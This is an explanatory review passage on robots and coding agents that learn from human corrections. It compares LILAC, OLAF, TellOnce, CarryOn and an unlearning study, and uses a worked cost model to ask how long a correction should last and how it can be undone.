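*No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) uses speech to change only the current motion. In its system, LILAC, a person guides a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. The gripper can move and turn in six ways, so LILAC uses the person's latest words to set what the two axes control. If a book doesn't line up with the shelf, the person can say "tilt down a little bit" and then use the joystick to turn the gripper.

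LILAC puts each new correction on top of a stack and follows the one at the top. When a correction is no longer needed, the person presses a button to remove it, so they control how long it lasts. They can't cancel it by speaking, because LILAC interprets each remark without reference to earlier ones and so can't process "undo that" or "no, the other way".

Twelve people tried LILAC on desk tasks such as opening a drawer and watering a plant. They completed more tasks with it than with a version that accepted only one instruction, given at the start, or with a robot that worked on its own. But some did most of a task in correction mode, moving the arm along one axis at a time. A correction that lasts until someone cancels it can stay in force long after the problem is fixed.

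Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, argue that a robot that only follows corrections will repeat its mistakes. Their system, OLAF, also retrains the robot's neural-network policy so that the mistake does not recur in later attempts.

In OLAF, a person watches the robot, presses a stop button when it goes wrong and types what it should have done. Because people take a second or two to react, OLAF treats the moments just before the stop as the mistake. GPT-4 receives the correction, the positions of the robot and the objects, and a list of small movements, and picks the one that best fits the words. OLAF adds this movement to the robot's recorded actions in those moments, then trains the policy on the edited recording and the earlier demonstrations.

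A robot that keeps a correction has to learn which situations it applies to as well as how long it lasts. Storing only the words would not work, because "move to the left" may be right when the target is on the left but would be wrong the next time the target is on the right. OLAF avoids this problem by training the policy to link the corrected movement to the camera images from that moment.

In four simulated tasks, the policy's average success rate was 46% when the researchers retrained it on unedited recordings and 64% when they used OLAF with detailed corrections. The average was already 55% when GPT-4 chose the movements without seeing a correction, so just over half of the gain did not depend on the person's words. On a real arm, where a person could also take over control, success rose from 35% to 74% in one task and from 53% to 71% in another.

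One student typed all of OLAF's corrections, which addressed mistakes such as moving away from an object the robot had to pick up. Nobody would want the robot to repeat these mistakes, so making the corrections permanent was safe. Making a correction permanent is less safe when it expresses a preference about height, which may depend on the occasion.

LILAC's users could end a correction whenever they liked, but in all three cases the researchers decided which motions a correction could affect. The experiments tested whether people could get a robot to perform an assigned motion or task, so the results are not evidence of how long people wanted their corrections to apply.

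### Words that set the scope

A person can say when or where a spoken correction applies. "Always carry cups lower" is a request for a permanent change, while "lower this time" is a request for a temporary one. "Lower near the laptop" limits where the change applies rather than how long it lasts. The cup robot can't represent that limit by raising its lowness weight, because lowness is averaged over the whole motion. It would need a separate feature for lowness near the laptop, which could have a weight of 0.8 while the weight on lowness elsewhere stayed at 0.2.

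A push doesn't show how long a correction should apply. The person with the open cupboard door and the person who dislikes high arcs might press the arm in the same way. The word "lower" by itself leaves the duration just as unclear, so speech has an advantage only when people also say when or for how long the correction applies.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses phrases such as "this time" and "from now on" to sort corrections to coding agents, which are language models that write and edit software. If a user has asked for concise answers, "be detailed this time" changes only the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the stored preference. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project alone.

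When a message seems to contain a correction, TellOnce reads the recent conversation to work out what the user is referring to. It then extracts the behaviour they want, where it applies and any exceptions, and compares the result with its existing rules. It can add, revise or replace a rule only if the user's own words support the change. If the scope remains unclear, it doesn't store a lasting rule.

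To test the sorting, the researchers took 24 behaviours from past corrections and phrased each one in eight ways:

| Type of instruction | Correct treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For the current task only | Do not store | 48 of 48 |
| Reusable, but unclear about when it applies | Wait | 24 of 24 |
| Lasting | Store | 113 of 120 |

TellOnce never made an instruction permanent when it shouldn't have. It was less reliable at recording exactly what a lasting instruction meant. Two independent judges agreed that it had preserved the behaviour, scope and trigger in 105 of the 120 cases.

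This is good evidence that a language model can recognise scope when the wording makes it clear. It is weak evidence about "lower" on its own, because the researchers decided what counted as lasting when they wrote the phrases, rather than asking users what they had meant.

Storing a correction also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with preferences drawn from one person's coding sessions. Agents followed 32% of the applicable preferences with no stored rules, 55% with all the rules written into their instructions, and 70% when TellOnce gave them rules with a defined scope and checked their work. A reward weight avoids this problem because the planner uses it every time it scores a motion, but the robot may still apply the weight in situations the person didn't have in mind.

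*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to robots. Its planner has instructions to save lasting preferences in the user's profile and leave temporary requests in the current conversation. After each plan ends, another program checks the dialogue for lasting preferences the planner missed. A user who has said they are vegetarian can later say "Serve me food", and the robot should take their diet into account. If the user withdraws a preference, the system removes or replaces it.

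CarryOn also stores information about the user separately from information about the place. This would help the cup robot, because "lower" might reflect the person's taste or a low shelf in one kitchen. The robot should remember the person's taste in other kitchens, but apply a correction prompted by the shelf only where the shelf is. The paper's main results cover how well the robot avoids collisions and recovers from failures, so they don't show how reliably CarryOn separates lasting requests from temporary ones.

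### When should the robot keep a change?

If the correction itself doesn't reveal its scope, the person's next reaction may help. In an invented example, lasting and one-off intent start out equally likely, and the robot returns to the high arc for the next cup. Someone who wanted a lasting change repeats the correction with probability 0.9. Someone who wanted a one-off change repeats it with probability 0.1, perhaps because the cupboard door is still open. After one repeat, the probability that the person wants a lasting change is

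(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second repeat would raise the probability that the correction was meant to last to about 0.99. If the person instead lets the first high arc pass without comment, that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

The robot also has to weigh the cost of each mistake. Suppose wrongly keeping the change costs the person one correction, because they have to say "higher" once. Wrongly dropping it costs five, because they have to say "lower" on five later occasions. If p is the probability of lasting intent, keeping the change has an expected cost of 1 − p, and dropping it has an expected cost of 5p. Keeping it is cheaper when

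1 − p < 5p, or p > 1/6

At the initial probability of 0.5, the robot should therefore keep the change straight away. Waiting for the person to repeat the correction would give it better evidence, but would make the person do extra work.

Reverting once as a test can still make sense when a lasting change is less likely. Suppose the robot goes back to the high arc once and keeps the change only if the person repeats the correction. If they want a lasting change, they have to make one correction nine times out of ten and five corrections the remaining time, an average of 1.4. If they want a one-off change, they repeat the correction one time in ten and later have to undo it, an average of 0.2.

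| What the robot does | Expected cost when p = 0.5 | Expected cost when p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the change | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Drops the change | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Reverts once as a test | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The threshold of 1/6 only compares keeping the change with dropping it. At p = 0.2, keeping it is better than dropping it, but testing is better than either. The robot could also ask, "Just this once?" If people answer accurately, asking is the best option in both columns as long as answering takes less than 0.44 times the effort of making a correction.

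Under these assumptions, TellOnce's policy of not storing unclear corrections would be wrong for the cup robot. The policy makes more sense when an unwanted rule does more harm than a forgotten one. If wrongly keeping a change led to five more corrections and wrongly dropping it led to one, the threshold for keeping it would rise to 5/6. The robot should then not keep the change after the first correction, but should keep it after the second.

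The type of correction matters too, because people may not bother to repeat a push even when they want a lasting change. Suppose the probability that a person who wants a lasting change repeats the push falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while the other numbers stay the same. If the person doesn't push again, the probability of lasting intent falls only to 0.36, which is above 1/6, so the robot should keep the change. With the original numbers, it should have dropped it.

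Real values for these probabilities are hard to find. A narrow search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that asked people how long they meant a correction to last, although older studies may exist. Wang and Fitzgerald used a large set of real corrections, but they learn from when and how people intervened, which doesn't show how long people wanted the change to apply.

Researchers could collect this information by asking people, after each correction, whether they meant it for this motion, this task or later tasks too. They could then make the robot return to its earlier behavior and see who repeats the correction. This would let them estimate the starting probabilities and the repeat rates, and could show whether they differ between pushes and speech.

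### Undoing a lasting correction

A robot can keep changes more readily if people can easily undo them. How easy that is depends partly on where the system stores the correction:

| System | Where it stores the correction | How someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| LILAC | On a stack | Press a button |
| TellOnce | In a written rule | Withdraw the rule |
| Losey and colleagues' robot | In the reward weights | Push the other way or reset the weights |
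| OLAF | In a neural network | Retrain the network |

A stack or a list of rules keeps corrections separate, so someone can remove one without changing the rest. Reward weights and neural networks combine corrections, which becomes a problem when several people share a robot and one of them moves out, withdraws consent or turns out to have taught it something harmful.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulate this problem with two robots, one that delivers an object through a gap in a wall and one with a three-joint arm. Three scripted users take turns correcting each robot, which retrains its policy after every session. The researchers then try to remove one user's influence, so that the robot matches the one they get by rerunning the whole simulation without that user.

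Some of the simulated users take full control until the end of an attempt. Others only nudge the robot, so the recorded action is a mixture:

recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's preferred action

Here α is the strength of the nudge. At α = 0.3, 70% of the recorded action comes from the robot, including anything earlier users taught it.

Suppose Ana teaches a robot to carry cups at 10 cm instead of 30 cm. Ben wants them at 20 cm and nudges the robot 30% of the way there. The recorded height is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 cm. Without Ana's teaching, it would have been 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27 cm. Deleting Ana's data leaves Ben's recording at 13 cm, which still reflects what she taught the robot. If Ben had taken full control, the recording would have been 20 cm with or without Ana's teaching.

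The most successful removal method for takeovers was to go back to the policy saved before the person's first session and repeat everyone else's sessions in their original order. Pathak and Krishna measured how far the result was from the target robot, where 1 is about the difference that random variation in training would produce:

| Simulated robot | After takeovers | After nudges with α = 0.3 |
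|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| Three-joint arm | 0.90 | 1.69 |

The method worked for takeovers but not for nudges of this strength. Deleting the person's data and retraining on all the remaining data at once failed even for takeovers, mainly because it lost the order of the sessions. With nudges, correcting the recorded actions only partly helped, because the removed person had also affected which situations the robot got into, and so what the other users could correct.

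These differences are small. Even before removal, the robot's distance from the target was only 1.0 to 1.75 times the random variation, so the findings rely on comparisons across many runs. The nudges were also calculated mixtures of actions, not forces from people, and the robots had no reward weights.

The same problem can still arise with reward weights. Suppose Ana presses the cup robot's arm down, which raises its lowness weight from 0.2 to 0.7, and the robot takes the low path. Ben prefers the high arc, so he pushes the arm back up, which lowers the weight by 0.4, to 0.3. If the robot later removes Ana's correction by subtracting the 0.5 she added, the weight becomes −0.2, which rewards height itself. If Ana had never corrected the robot, Ben would have had no reason to push, and the weight would still be 0.2.

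An operator might instead stop accepting new corrections from the person and let everyone else keep correcting the robot. Pathak and Krishna tried this with the delivery robot after one user had taught it to use a gap that everyone else disliked. After eight more rounds, the share of trips in which the robot used the gap was still 10 percentage points higher than the target robot's, down from 66 points higher at the start. The difference remained because each training session reused some of the person's old corrections. When the researchers deleted these corrections, it fell to 1 point.

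Finding out whose corrections to remove can also be hard. When one of three users was clearly harmful, repeating the sessions without each person in turn identified the harmful user in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users who had random preferences, this method ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections did.

To repeat the sessions, operators need a log of everyone's corrections, including those of the person who wants to be removed. Pathak and Krishna therefore advise operators to delete the log when they finish, along with any copies of the policy saved after that person's first session.
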